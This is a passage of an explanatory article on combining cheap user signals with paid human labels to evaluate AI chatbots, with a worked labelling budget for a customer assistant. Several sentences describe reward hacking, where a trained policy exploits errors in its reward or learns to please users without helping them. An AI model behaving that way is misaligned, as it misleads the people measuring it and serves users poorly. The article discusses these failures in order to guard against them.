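$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(H) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,S) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)\Big]$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(H,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Substituting that value gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{(1-r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(H)}{n}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between signal and label across individual answers. Without the signal, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(H)/n$. With it, $n$ labels are therefore worth $n/(1-r^2)$ labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, express the same result as the share of labels saved, which is $r^2$.

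| Correlation $r$ | What 1,000 labels are worth | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1,330 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2,780 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5,260 | 81% |

Gao and colleagues point out that a strong negative correlation helps just as much. The method also works when users don't react, because the company can record "no reaction" as one more value of the signal. If silence is only weakly related to quality, $r$ is low and the company saves little.

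Rare signals barely reduce the number of paid labels needed. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are good and 0.1% get a heart. Even if every heart goes to a good answer, the correlation $r$ between hearts and good answers can't exceed 0.026, so 1,000 labels combined with the hearts give a less precise estimate than 1,001 labels alone.

The correlation can also be much lower than a company expects. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used older automatic scores where a company would use user signals, and saved only 7–13% of the cost. One score ranked whole question-answering systems well, but its correlation with people's judgements of a single system's answers was only 0.31. The correlation of 0.95 that Han and colleagues found also compares whole systems, in their case ten versions of Meta's chatbot, so it can't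 be used as $r$ in this formula.

Noise in the labels also limits the saving. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, disagreement between annotators added as much variance as real differences in quality did, so even a score that tracked quality perfectly would only have halved the number of labels needed for the same precision.

The formula also needs a random sample, but a company that wants to fix problems will prefer to label difficult cases. It can label more of them without skewing the average by giving each one less weight. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, label cases more often where they expect larger errors in the cheap rating, then weight each correction by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a disputed conversation is five times as likely to get a label as an ordinary one, its correction counts one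 fifth as much.

### Why training doesn't get the same saving

This method corrects an average, but training depends on how answers compare, and applying the same correction to every answer can't fix a wrong ranking. To fix the ranking, the company needs to know which answers the signal overrates, which requires labels on many kinds of answers.

Some methods apply a similar correction to the training loss, as Xia and colleagues do for AI labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, proved that if such a correction removes all the bias, part of the random error depends on the number of human labels, and more cheap labels can't reduce it. The only exception is when the two sources are perfectly correlated. Their own method therefore leaves in some bias to reduce the random error. With plentiful cheap labels, the best share of the bias to remove is

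$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + s/n}$$

where $B$ is the bias that the cheap labels add to a training step, $n$ is the number of human labels in that step, and $s$ is the variance per human label that the cheap labels can't explain. If the cheap labels are nearly unbiased and human labels are scarce, $a$ is close to 0 and the cheap labels do most of the work. If the bias is large, $a$ is close to 1.

Even a good correction applies only to answers like those in the data. A policy trained against the corrected reward writes new answers and may learn to favour those the reward still overrates. This hardly shows in the measured correlation, as the earlier example of a rare trick showed. Chaganty and colleagues describe a case in which developers optimised summarisation systems until they scored as well as human writers on an automatic measure, while people's ratings of the summaries barely improved.

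### Finding problems, approving releases and giving rewards

The risk of using a business signal depends on how much a company relies on it to make decisions. The safest use is choosing which conversations people should read, because a misleading signal then mostly wastes a reader's time. Before and during a 2025 event, Adobe used testers' thumbs-down ratings and flags for off-topic questions to guide experts who were checking its assistant. According to *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (2025), 188 of the 624 interactions reviewed had problems that needed fixing. The review had no random sample for comparison, so we can't tell how much these signals helped.

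Signals that are too rare for training can still be useful here. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a tool that comments on research papers. Users disliked only 283 comments, about 1%, but reading those comments showed the developers that the tool should focus on substantial issues and nitpick less. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) suggests also flagging messages in which programmers sound strongly negative or positive. These methods won't find bad answers that users like, so reviewers should also read some randomly chosen conversations.

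Using a signal to approve a release is riskier, because a wrong decision affects every user. The company can reduce the risk by labelling a random sample of the new version's answers and using the signal only to make the estimate from those labels more precise. Labels on the old version's answers aren't enough, since the new version may have learned to please users in ways that don't help them. A good average can also hide rare but serious harm. And if the company tests 20 versions and releases the one with the best signal, it is optimising for the signal even if it never trains on that signal.

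Using the signal as a reward carries the most risk, because the policy can learn to exploit the signal's errors and repeat them in every conversation. A company should do this only after using labels to find where the signal goes wrong. It should start with a small weight, as Meta did with hearts in its moderate version, and judge the result with labels not used in training.

### A monthly budget for the customer assistant

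Suppose the assistant handles 500,000 conversations a month, of which 10,000 involve dangerous requests, such as attempts to take over an account. The company has $40,000 a month for labels. It can't afford a typical vendor contract of $500,000, so its own support staff do most of the labelling. At Airbnb, 40 support agents each labelled about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work and stayed about as productive as their colleagues. At that rate, 40 agents would produce 6,000 labels in about 14 working days.

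This example assumes that a label costs $5 from support staff and $25 from a security specialist, and that both are accurate. (If support staff agreed with each other only 70% of the time, getting as much information as one accurate label provides would cost two and a half times as much.) About 70% of the assistant's answers are good. The business signal is what the customer does next, and its correlation with the labels is 0.5.

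| Purpose | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test dangerous requests before release | 400 | $10,000 |
| Compare the current version with the new one | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| Resolve disputed conversations | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| Check apparent successes | 1,000 | $5,000 |

To compare two versions, the company shows the new one to a random 5% of customers, and staff judge 1,000 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. With labels alone, the margin of error on the difference in quality is about 4.0 percentage points. Adding the signals reduces it to about 3.5 points, which would otherwise take 670 extra labels costing $3,300. If the correlation were 0.3, the signals would save only about $1,000. The company can get the same benefit more simply by dividing conversations into those with a positive signal and those without, then sampling each group in proportion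 to its size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also recommends starting with a simple sample grouped by cheap scores and adding corrections only if they are worthwhile.

The paid labels on disputed conversations are for training. Suppose the business signal is wrong in half of the disputed conversations but only a fifth of all conversations. Labelling 3,000 disputed conversations would then correct about 1,500 records, compared with about 600 if the 3,000 were chosen at random from all conversations.

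Staff can check 100 answers that seemed to satisfy the customer for each of ten common types of request. If 20% of these answers are wrong for one type and 5% for the others, that type will almost always stand out. The company can then stop using customers' thanks as a reward for that type, or use the labels in a correction such as CleanRM.

The specialists test the new version on dangerous requests before any customer sees it. If they find no failures in 400 tests, and the tests resemble real requests, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. That could still mean up to 75 harmful answers a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure and cost $75,000, nearly twice the budget. The company may do better to have the assistant pass these requests to a person.
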